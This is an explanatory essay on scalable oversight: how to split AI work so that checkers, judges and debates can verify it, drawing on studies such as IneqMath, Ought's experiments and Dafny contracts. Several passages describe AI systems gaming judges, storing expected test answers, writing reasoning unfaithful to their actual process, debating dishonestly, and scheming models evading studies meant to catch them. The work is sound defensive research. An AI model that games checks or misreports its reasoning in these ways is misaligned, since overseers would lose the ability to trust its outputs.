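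Program checkers examine the whole computation, including faults in the hardware or operating system, and they don't need access to the program's code. So an overseer could use one on an AI system whose internal workings she doesn't understand. But each checker works for only one mathematical problem. Someone has to find a relationship between answers that wrong answers are likely to break, and nobody has found one for the question of whether a school meals programme raised attendance.

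### How far a test can resist cheating

*Maestro Order* argues that checks against an exact specification are harder to game than AI judges. A system under pressure to win approval tends to find outputs that a judge wrongly accepts, so the judge's error rate rises over time. The error rate of Freivalds' test stays the same, however strong the pressure on the system to produce a wrong matrix product that passes.

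The paper also puts software tests in this robust class, which seems too generous. A fixed set of tests covers only some inputs, and a program could pass by storing the expected answers. Freivalds' test is robust because it catches every wrong product at least half the time and the system can't predict the random column. When only an AI judge is available, *Maestro Order* recommends asking it for a concrete flaw instead of a rating, and using a different model from the one that did the work. The supporting results come from a simulation, so it is still uncertain how well this works with real judges.

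### A right answer from bad reasoning

A pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right, so any test of the answer will pass it. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2.

If the overseer needs only the value of 16/64, the bad method does no harm. The method matters if she plans to rely on the pupil's next answer, or if she asked for the reasoning itself, as with a mathematical proof. It also matters if the test of the answer is weak, as with a question that has six options, where a blind guess is right one time in six.

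In AI training, outcome supervision judges the final answer and process supervision judges the steps that led to it. A developer who rewards only final answers would reinforce the crossing-out method each time it happened to work. Most early comparisons concerned mathematics. *Maestro Order* summarises that research as finding that models trained to score each step outperform checks on the outcome alone.

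Checking the steps takes more work than checking only the result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) nevertheless consider it essential when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result. They also warn that people who get too many requests to verify small steps may start approving them by habit. Another problem is that the steps a model writes down do not always match what happened inside it, so approving the written argument doesn't show that the model used it. This doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but it could matter a great deal when deciding whether to trust the model in future.

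### Grading proofs as well as answers

Inequality problems are useful for measuring the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning. Suppose a model is asked for the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. Setting a = b = 1 shows that C can't be more than 2, and the model might stop there and answer 2. That is correct, but one example doesn't prove that 2 works for every a and b. The model still has to show that a + b − 2√(ab) is never negative, which is true because it equals (√a − √b)².

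Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called IneqMath from questions of this type. Medallists at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote 200 new test problems, and a separate group of experts reviewed them. Some problems ask for the best constant, and others ask which relation, such as ≥ or <, holds between two expressions. One AI judge checks the final answer. Four others read the solution, each looking for a different kind of flaw:

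- a general conclusion drawn from a few examples
- a missing or unjustified step
- a rounded number used where the argument needs an exact one
- an arithmetic mistake

Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five judges. The last column below shows the second score divided by the first, which is the share of right answers that also passed the four checks on the reasoning.

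| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

The two scores rank the models differently. Grok 3 mini gave the most right answers, nearly twice as many as o3, but o3 gave more than three times as many solutions that passed every check. Anyone choosing between them by final answers alone would pick Grok 3 mini, even though its arguments were much weaker.

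Missing or unjustified steps were the most common flaw, appearing in 85% of solutions on average. Generalising from examples appeared in 60%, and arithmetic mistakes in only 7%. A missing step can still be correct, and some of these models may have been able to supply the justification they left out. The low scores therefore show that most of the solutions were not proofs, not that the reasoning behind them was wrong.

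The scores also depended on how much the models could write. The table uses a limit of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a higher limit, o3 levelled off at about 31%, while o1 stayed at 8% even with 40,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6% at the standard limit. In a separate experiment on 40 of the problems, it scored 43%, then 48% after criticising and revising its own work, a gain of two solutions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

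The grading method is itself a form of decomposition. Sheng and colleagues first tried a single AI judge that looked for all the flaws at once, but it agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. The specialised judges did much better. Of the four that examined reasoning, three agreed with people on 91% to 96% of solutions, though the fourth, which checked arithmetic, agreed on only 71%.

This method divides the checking by type of flaw, so every judge still reads the whole solution. The overseer doesn't have to decide where one step ends and the next begins. But a solution with an error outside the four types could still pass. The judges may also be less reliable on the test set, because the human labels came from the development problems, which included ones that experts had removed from the test set for being too easy.

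Software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, which avoids most of these difficulties. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. Sheng and colleagues kept to ordinary mathematical writing because language models learn mostly from natural language and may solve problems they can't yet express formally.

### Splitting until each part has a test

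An overseer can also plan how to split a task around the checks she has. Tomašev and colleagues call this "contract-first decomposition". Under their rule, a task is handed over only if there is a precise way to verify its outcome. If the outcome would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated software test.

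Part 2 of the school meals tree suits this rule well. The judge can test whether merging the files lost a school by counting the schools before and after. She can test the averaging loop by running it on three months of invented data whose average she already knows. She should agree on these tests before the agent starts, because otherwise the agent might organise its code in a way that is hard to test.

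For parts without such a test, the framework offers other forms of verification. An outside auditor can inspect the work. A cryptographic proof can show that the agent ran a particular program on particular data, even if the data must stay secret, but it can't show that this was the right program to run. Several agents can also judge the result independently and be rewarded for agreeing with the majority. This last method measures agreement, and agents built on the same model may make the same mistake. Tomašev and colleagues list dependence on a small number of models as a risk.

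The rule doesn't cover tasks that can't be split into parts anyone can verify. Judging whether an experiment on one model is relevant to the next may be such a task. Taken literally, the rule would either require endless splitting or forbid the task.

Elsewhere in the framework, Tomašev and colleagues accept that some tasks are like this. They say work such as open-ended research needs either an agent the overseer already trusts or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. They add a dispute procedure for subjective work. The agent puts down a deposit before it starts, and its work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and puts down a matching deposit. If automatic methods can't resolve the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

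This procedure helps when the client can see that something is wrong and needs someone to rule on it. It does little about a flaw that nobody notices, because the period runs out and the work stands. If the flaw is found later, the agent's reputation suffers, but by then the client may have acted on the result. A deposit cannot replace evidence in deciding whether to release an AI model that might be scheming.

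### Which check suits which task

| Check | Suits | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test of the result | Matrix products, sorting, factoring | Whether the method will work next time |
| Test on sample cases | Software and data processing | Faults on other inputs, and answers tailored to the tests |
| Check of the steps | Proofs, and analyses whose conclusion has no test | Considerations that no step mentions, and reasoning the model didn't write down |
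| Result and steps together | Problems with answers that are easy to guess, or methods that people will reuse | Flaws outside both checks |
| Outside reviewer or panel | Work that depends on judgement | Mistakes that the reviewers share |

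## How much context each checker needs

Most parts of an argument rely on something outside them, such as a definition or an earlier result. A checker who reads the whole work sees these, but one who sees only a single part may be unable to judge it, or may judge it confidently and get it wrong.

Leaf 2b of the school meals tree could easily become hard in this way. The judge has four lines of code in which a loop adds up attendance from month 1 to month n. Whether the loop reaches the last month depends on n, which the program might set 300 lines earlier. She could look it up in seconds with the whole file open, but she can't answer the question from the four lines alone, however careful she is.

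### A line that is right alone and wrong in its place

A well-known false proof that 2 = 1 goes like this:

1. Let a and b be equal and not zero, so a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise: (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

A checker who sees only lines 4 and 5 will probably pass the cancellation as routine, but line 1 makes it a division by zero.

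A stricter checker might reject line 5 because nothing she sees rules out a = b. But she would also reject the same line in a sound proof that had established earlier that a and b differ. Without the earlier lines, she cannot judge both proofs correctly. One extra line is enough here, but whoever prepares her material has to know which line she needs.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

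Ought (2020) tested this kind of isolated judging on people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Ought's employees read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. They supported the claim with a small tree of sub-claims and short quotations. Another expert who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said the aim was to learn whether amplification, debate and related methods are viable.

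Each judge saw only one step. Judges of a sub-claim saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal. Judges of the main claim saw the sub-claims, which they had to assume were true, and a rebuttal. At least four people judged each step, and one weak step was enough to reject the main claim. In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, the judge usually reads the whole exchange.

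The main analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgements.

| What the judges had | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Sub-claims, each with quotations | 42% | 91% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. The evidence helped, but these figures make the method look better than it is. Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, so that more than 80% of acceptances would be correct. With another reasonable setting, only 60% of the claims accepted from the larger trees were true. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

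Ought then looked at nine false claims that the judges had accepted under a fixed setting. In some cases the judges lacked context. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations from a review called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. The remarks that made this clear were spread over the review and were hard to condense into a 200-character rebuttal.

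In eight of the nine cases, though, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim said a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none connected the two. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A judge could have noticed the missing connection from the sub-claims alone, without seeing more of the review.

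AI checkers have the same trouble. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into chains of reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest kind to detect, for people and for every model tested. A model caught 31% of omissions when given a general instruction and 79% when the instruction listed the types of error, and it wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains in both cases. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model then wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. Checkers may therefore need a description of what could be missing more than they need extra text.

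The judges in Ought's experiment also rejected 12 true claims. In half of these, the evidence was indirect, as when a review conveyed that a film was good through a long description of its scenes. Each sentence in such a passage provides little evidence on its own, so short quotations lose most of it.

Ought concluded that judging step by step can separate some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of a few steps. It expected larger trees and rebuttals with explanations to help, but had not tried them. The results didn't establish that two levels worked better than one, and some judges of the two-level trees also had more text to read. The same employees wrote the claims and the trees, and they chose claims that suited small trees, so the results may not carry over to other claims.

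### Programming in ten-minute turns

An earlier trial gave people plenty of context but too little time to read it. From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber and collaborators at Ought asked volunteers to solve programming problems in relay. Each volunteer had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before handing over to the next. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem.

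The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was difficult to do in ten minutes.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and a few times needing the whole turn to read it. Turns went better when someone had left a task that the next player could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

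The organisers had made no rigorous comparison, and players might improve with practice, so they concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. The total time supports their caution, because 48 hours over 40 problems averages 72 minutes each, which is within the range one person would have needed. Four solutions is a poor result, but many chains may have stopped too soon.

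### Does splitting fail in general?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay result was predictable because people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. He had heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless and that players repeated each other's work, until one person ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn. He thinks companies provide far more evidence of this than any experiment could. For example, he expects a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law to write a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law.

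He accepts that some work divides well, as on a production line. But an overseer who relies on dividing problems to make AI safe needs it to work for nearly every problem, because one that nobody can divide properly may ruin the result. He called his essay a deliberately uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions more than his considered view.

An engineer who agreed explained why context matters so much in design work. The easiest way to solve a problem with a laser may be to change the software, or to notice that the customer's real requirement is slightly different. Ten people can find such solutions if they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge. He expected that a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, would fail.

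Several people replied that employees have different interests and cost money, whereas copies of one AI model could share a goal and be numerous enough to spend much of their effort on coordination. Wentworth answered that most people in bureaucracies already mean well, and that start-ups of about 20 people with a common aim still have coordination problems, since people still have to find out what their colleagues know and need.

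He was more receptive to the point that developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, and he thought researchers should test this on people. Before anyone played, the critic who raised this point had expected the relay to go badly, though he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. Since the critic predicted the failure without giving up on splitting, the relay does little to settle the disagreement.

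Wentworth's objection is strongest against iterated amplification, which depends on people to find good ways to split a task. But the film review experiment shows that people can also misjudge a split they are given. People who had read the whole review made the trees, and the judges still accepted false claims.

### Separate contexts for an AI model

An AI model's context is the text it receives before it writes, so researchers can control it exactly. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of answering multiple-choice questions. The model either reasoned step by step, or wrote sub-questions and answered them in the same context, or answered each sub-question in a fresh context that left out the original question. In the third method, if the original question is whether the band The Shins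 formed before Paramore, one copy of the model is asked only when The Shins formed and another only when Paramore did. The model then answers the original question from the two dates.

Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the answer. One test of this inserted a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that reasoning. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the model never mentioned this influence in its reasoning.

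| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Loss of accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in fresh contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The middle row helps separate the effects of splitting and isolation. Splitting alone accounts for most of the rise in changed answers. The model became more resistant to the suggestion only with fresh contexts, because the context of a copy asked when a band formed doesn't include the user's belief. The suggestion is in context again when the model writes the final answer, which may be why some of the effect remained.

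Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, failed to get an answer, and then repeated the sub-question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought further training might reduce this loss. They tested one model, from the Claude 1.3 generation, on 1,200 questions, and had no direct access to its real reasoning. In a further test, where every worked example had "A" as its correct answer, the three methods hardly differed.

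### Does a fresh session make a better checker?

More recent experiments have applied the same idea to reviewing finished work. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 synthetic documents with 150 planted errors. A reviewer in a fresh session saw the document but not the conversation that had produced it. A second review worked clearly better in a fresh session than in the original one. An early version of the paper also reported that fresh-session review had advantages over a single review and over review by a subagent, but these came from one run and were not significant across runs.

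*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) includes a re-analysis that scored fresh-session review at 28.6% and same-session review at 27.1%. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. A gap this small could easily be due to chance. Both scores are also low, so a fresh session did little to make a weak reviewer reliable. In a related experiment mentioned in the paper, another round of review made results worse, with 62% more false alarms.

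Earlier work in a session can affect a checker even when that work is unrelated to the current item. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) gave models identical checking tasks, but some models also had in their context a completed exchange in which a different item had been audited and repaired. Those models were more lenient and raised fewer false alarms about correct reasoning, but a more lenient checker is also likely to miss more real errors. An overseer who runs thousands of checks in one long session to save money may therefore get different verdicts from one who starts a new session for each check.

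A checker in a fresh session still uses the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that it can find errors because it can compare several attempts at the same task, concentrate on one claim, and look up a source that the original attempts missed. But a blind spot shared by all copies of the model can persist if nobody examines the relevant claim.

### What to show and what to hold back

Extra context makes a part easier to judge, but it also gives the checkers more opportunities to make the same mistake. Suppose two checkers read the whole school meals report, and each misses the same flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. If a persuasive introduction misleads both in 10% of cases, and each still misses the flaw 20% of the time overall, both miss it about 11% of the time. Two checkers who see only the part they are judging never read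 the introduction, but each is more likely to miss the flaw because they lack context. If their mistakes are independent, they do better as a pair than the two who read the whole report only when each misses the flaw less than a third of the time.

Context also takes time to read. An 80-page report contains perhaps 40,000 words, so a thousand checkers would read 40 million words in total if each read the whole report, and half a million if each read one page of context.

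One compromise is to show a checker only what came before the step she is checking. In *VERDICT* (2026), AI checkers judge a model's reasoning about an image as the model writes it, so they can reject a bad step before anything builds on it. They see the image, the question and all the steps accepted so far. A checker with this much context could see line 1 of the false proof when she reached line 5. She would not know the final answer, so it couldn't sway her. However, she may take a wrong step as given if an earlier checker accepted it.

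*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) shows its checker the later steps of a mathematical solution too, which helps when a step's purpose becomes clear only later. But it tells the checker to judge each step only by whether it follows from the problem and the steps before it. The checker therefore has to ignore information it has already read, and the experiment with suggested answers gives some reason to doubt that models do this well.

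For leaf 2b, the overseer could provide the loop, the line that sets n, and the number of months in the data, but not the report's conclusion or other checkers' verdicts. She should also let the checker ask for more, because whoever prepares the material may not know what matters. In a debate, the opponent can supply a missing line if the rules allow enough text, but Ought's 200-character limit was often too short for this.

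Some errors are visible only when several facts appear together. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) had AI models check reasoning about medical statements. The checkers were often more than 70% accurate, even where the models answering the questions were right less than half the time. They did worst when an error depended on several interacting factors. For example, a drug's dose and schedule might each look normal while the daily total is dangerous, so one checker has to see both.

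## When every part is right and the whole is wrong

An overseer who has judged every part correctly still has to draw the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano count an argument as flawed if one of its answers is wrong or if a claim in it does not follow from the parts beneath it. Checking the lowest-level parts can reveal only wrong answers, so the steps that connect the parts need a separate check.

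### What the combination rule has to get right

Li and colleagues require that a combination rule give the right answer to the whole whenever the answers to the parts are right. The claim that a given split meets this condition is separate from the parts, and it can be false even when every part is true.

The Fermat test shows how strict this condition is. Suppose an AI system claims that 91 is composite and offers a single part, that 2⁹⁰ leaves a remainder other than 1 when divided by 91. Both the part and the claim are true. But 341 is also composite, and 2³⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. The part is then false, so an "all must be true" rule would give the wrong verdict that 341 is not composite. One repair is to change the claim to "The Fermat test with base 2 proves that n is composite", which is true for 91 and false for 341, as the part is.

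The school meals tree needs the same correction. The programme may have raised attendance even if merging the files dropped a school from the data. So "all must be true" is the right rule only if the top claim is that the report has shown a rise in attendance.

Even then, the tree lacks a leaf about searching through subgroups. If the agent tested 200 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, about ten would appear significant even if the programme did nothing. A valid tree needs another leaf, such as a statement that the agent chose this comparison before seeing any results.

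Li and colleagues rely on this condition to prove that Bob can catch a false claim. If the rule is correct and Alice is wrong about the whole, she must also be wrong about at least one part, so Bob has an error to find. If the split is invalid, she could be right about every part and wrong only about the whole, and Bob would find nothing however often they repeated the debate.

Their safeguard is to have all parties agree, before the debate starts, on a simple rule that a person can easily verify meets the condition. A debater who proposes a split that breaks the rule loses immediately. This gives Alice a reason to offer only splits whose validity the judge can see. The safeguard doesn't protect a judge who accepts a split that only looks complete. The judge also has to get this right at every level, because Alice proposes a new split each time. A debate six levels deep involves six splits,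 and the full tree with ten parts per split contains 111,111.

### True facts about different people

Researchers often measure the accuracy of AI-written text by splitting it into short facts and checking each one against a source such as Wikipedia. FActScore, a widely used measure of this kind, is the percentage of facts that the source supports. A text counts as fully accurate on this measure if the source supports every fact in it.

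*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a short biography of Dick Hanley, written by a Llama 2 model, that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia covers two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Every fact in the biography has support, so its FActScore is 100%, but the man it describes never existed.

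To see how common this was, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They gave each model five retrieved passages, which could be about different people, and told it to write a biography from them. Human annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models. They scored each biography with FActScore and with a stricter rule, D-FActScore, which requires a single person's page to support all the facts in any group that a reader would take to be about one person.

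| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see in the text | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 (13b) | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 (13b) | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama looked more accurate than Tulu when annotators checked facts separately, but less accurate when they grouped them. It was good at copying sentences from the passages but poor at distinguishing between people. One biography, of a John Hemming, combined facts about three men, and its accuracy score fell from 100% to 71% when the facts were grouped.

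These models are now old, and current ones may make the mistake less often. But the fault in the scoring rule doesn't depend on the model, and it could also affect training. *FactAlign* (2024), which aims to make models' long answers more factual, defines an answer's factuality as an aggregate of separately checked facts. Training on such a score alone would not reward a model for distinguishing the two Dick Hanleys.

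The stricter rule has limits too. When Chiang and Lee automated it, Llama's score was 86.4%, eight points above the human figure, although the three models ranked in the same order. The rule also needs sources already sorted by person, which Wikipedia provides and the open web often doesn't. And it deals only with mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and the nonsensical "because" would lower neither score.

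Errors can also appear when an AI system writes checked facts back into prose. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a process that split texts into claims and merged claims into new biographies. If both stages had worked perfectly, the biographies would have been 100% accurate, but their accuracy was 94.4% for one model's data and 92.7% for another's. In a sample of 20 faulty biographies, merging had introduced the error in five. The paper describes such errors as relatively rare. Still, an overseer who approves a list of claims and then publishes a merged version is publishing text that nobody has checked.

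### True events in the wrong order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent, his relationship with Amy ends, and Amy later goes out with John. A second version reports the same events but puts the outing before the violence. This makes it seem that Amy provoked Mike, even though every event happened.

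Zheng and colleagues produced stories like this from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. An AI model divided each summary into events. A program shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new story one event at a time, treating each as happening after the one before it. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 such stories. At each level of difficulty, they judged that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of the stories and that the events were intact in at least 98%.

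The difficulty depends on the shuffle, which is the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and gives a shuffle of 0.1. That falls within the hardest level, from 0.05 to 0.15. The easiest level, from 0.8 to 0.9, is close to a complete reversal.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic checkers, given the source, rated accurate summaries above shuffled ones. On their scale, guessing scores 50 and a perfect checker scores 100.

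| Method | Average over four levels | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, fact by fact | 50.5 | 49.7 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text at once | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| DoveScore, facts and their order | 65.3 | 57.9 |

GPT-4o mini also did the checking for FActScore and DoveScore. Checking fact by fact, it did no better than chance, because the false stories contained no false facts. It did better with the whole text, though still poorly. These are weak models by current standards, so the gap between the methods is more informative than the scores. The stories were all in English and AI-written, and may differ from what a human propagandist would write.

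DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' remedy. It separates events from lasting descriptions, such as the number of hearts an octopus has, and then compares the order of the events with the source:

score = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here E is the share of event facts that are true, D is the share of descriptive facts that are true, and α is the proportion of all facts that are events. O is 1 minus the shuffle of the true events. If a story has five true descriptions and five true events, but two neighbouring events are swapped, it scores 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95, while an accurate story scores 1. More true descriptions would bring the false story's score even closer to 1. The difference is also so small that one mistake in sorting the events could hide it, which may be why DoveScore did little better than chance at the hardest level.

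An overseer could instead add parts that state the order of events, such as "the violence came before the outing". Five events need only four of these parts, one for each consecutive pair. But a text can also imply blame, contrast or cause, and the overseer would have to think of each implication before adding a part for it.

### Asking whether the answers support the conclusion

Barnes and Christiano found the same problem in debates between people. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each true but together suggested something false. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, but none was wrong on its own.

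They solved this by adding a question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can now accept every claim and still dispute the conclusion. In the Amy and Mike example, the honest debater would agree that all the events happened but argue that the violence came first, so the outing could not have caused it. In the school meals debate, Bob could accept all six leaves but point out that the agent had tested 200 subgroups.

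This turns the combination step into a part that the debaters can dispute like any other. That part may still be hard, because the judge has to consider all the answers at once, which splitting was meant to avoid. If the question is still too hard, the debaters split it again, and that split also needs an added question. The process ends only when the judge can see for herself that some conclusion follows.

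Somebody also has to notice the problem. In Ought's film review experiment, when judges went wrong, it was usually because they didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, even though they were free to reject the step. The added question gives an opponent a chance and a reason to point out the gap, but it doesn't help if she hasn't noticed it either.

Barnes and Christiano have another rule for words that change their meaning between parts. A debater might use "Dick Hanley" to mean the swimmer in one branch and his namesake in another, depending on which is convenient. The organisers therefore save a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy which Dick Hanley the statement referred to. Since the copy doesn't know which branch the debate followed, it can't adapt its answer. The opponent can then quote any inconsistency to the judge.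 This works only if the opponent suspects that the word is ambiguous.

### Checking that verified functions fit together

Programmers connect parts more exactly by giving each function (a small piece of a program) a contract that states what it requires of its inputs and guarantees about its result. Suppose the code behind the school meals report contains these two functions, in a simplified notation.

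```
attendance(present, enrolled)
    requires   enrolled > 0  and  0 ≤ present ≤ enrolled
    ensures    0 ≤ result ≤ 100
    result  =  100 × present / enrolled

days_missed(rate)
    requires   0 ≤ rate ≤ 1
    ensures    0 ≤ result ≤ 190
    result  =  190 × (1 − rate)
```

The first function returns attendance as a percentage. The second takes attendance as a fraction and returns the average number of days missed in a 190-day school year. Both meet their specifications, so a checker who saw only one of them would be right to approve it. But if 93 of 100 pupils are present and the program passes the first function's result, 93, to the second, it reports −17,480 missed days.

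The contracts expose the mistake before anyone runs the program. The first function guarantees only that its result is at most 100, but the second requires an input of at most 1. Dividing the percentage by 100 before passing it to the second function fixes the problem.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. They write {P} f {Q} to mean that if condition P holds before f runs, Q holds afterwards. The rule for combining two functions is then:

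If {P} f {Q} and {R} g {S}, and Q implies R, then {P} f followed by g {S}.

*FM-Agent* (2026) explains that code calling a function must establish what the function requires and may then rely on what the function guarantees. Separate proofs about the functions then combine into a proof about the whole program. The check on the combination is "Q implies R", a small question that software can often answer. The contracts also give each checker the context they need, so the person checking `days_missed` never has to read the code of `attendance`.

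A contract guarantees only what it states. A version of `attendance` that always returned 50 would satisfy the contract above. To rule that version out, the guarantee would have to say that the result equals 100 × present / enrolled. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that code may pass verification against a specification too weak to capture what its author intended. Someone still has to judge whether the contract for the whole program describes what the user wanted.

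### How well AI models write contracts

AI models have had difficulty writing contracts that fit together. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Local Success Does Not Compose* with 400 programs of two to five functions each, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In 300 of the programs, each function passed its result to the next. The other 100 had more complicated connections.

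According to an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the chains by joining existing Python functions, having an AI model translate the result into Dafny, and keeping only programs that passed the verifier. They then deleted the contracts and asked 13 models, including the one that did the translation, to write new ones. Every program therefore had at least one set of contracts that worked.

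On the chains, the best model produced a program that passed the verifier in only 2% of cases, even with eight attempts, and most models managed less than 1%. In earlier tests with single functions, models had succeeded more than 58% of the time.

This comparison is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the single-function results come from different tests that used different functions. Xu and colleagues chose fairly complicated functions for their chains, and the models had to write contracts from scratch instead of filling in steps of a proof. If a model had a 58% chance with each function and the functions didn't affect each other, it would get all three right about 20% of the time. The actual rate was far lower, but the figures don't show how much of the difference came from fitting the functions together.

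The failures are better evidence. In the earlier version, Xu and colleagues sorted 900 of them and attributed 39% to contracts that did not carry the necessary information from one function to the next. In one case, a function correctly added up the digits of a number, but the model left out the guarantee that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative input, so the verifier rejected the program even though both functions were correct. Another 22% involved code that contradicted its own specification, and 14% involved reasoning that broke down over several steps.

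A sum of digits can't be negative, so that program would have run correctly. The verifier rejected it only because nobody had stated this guarantee. FActScore makes the opposite mistake, giving a text a perfect score even when the connection between its facts is false. Wrongly rejecting something is the safer mistake, but a method that rejects nearly everything has little practical use.

A complete program can also fail when its contracts are correct. According to *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), every required proof may succeed separately while the full program fails because of how the proof is structured or how the automated prover behaves.

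The earlier version of *Local Success Does Not Compose* attributed the models' low scores to their architecture. More recent results give reason to doubt that. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests models on proofs about system software written in Rust, success ranged from 17% to 94% depending on the model. The task is different, so these results don't show that those models could write the missing contracts for Xu and colleagues' programs. But they suggest that newer models may not repeat the older models' near-zero scores.

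An overseer can apply the idea to arguments in ordinary language by writing down what each part assumes and what it establishes. The code in part 2 of the school meals tree might measure attendance on one day each month, while the studies in part 3 support a statistical model for daily records. Writing this down would reveal the mismatch. But no verifier can confirm that "attendance" means the same thing in both places, so the judge has to check that herself.

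### Uncertain parts that share an assumption

So far, the parts have been either true or false, but evidence is usually less certain. An overseer can judge correctly how reliable each part is and still be misled by the parts together. In the school meals tree, studies A, B and C might all use the same survey. If the survey is faulty, all three may be wrong, and a majority vote won't correct the error.

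Suppose a developer has ten studies suggesting that its next AI model is not scheming. If the model is scheming, each study has a 20% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, all ten miss it with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on one assumption about how AI models behave, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, every study misses the scheming. If it is true, each study independently misses it one time in nine. Each still has a 20% chance of being wrong overall, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2.

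| If the model is scheming, the chance that | Independent studies | Studies with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| a particular study misses it | 20% | 20% |
| at least six of the ten miss it | 0.6% | 10% |
| all ten miss it | 1 in 10 million | 10% |

The shared assumption makes it about a million times more likely that all ten studies are wrong. Adding more studies of the same kind would not bring that probability below 10%.

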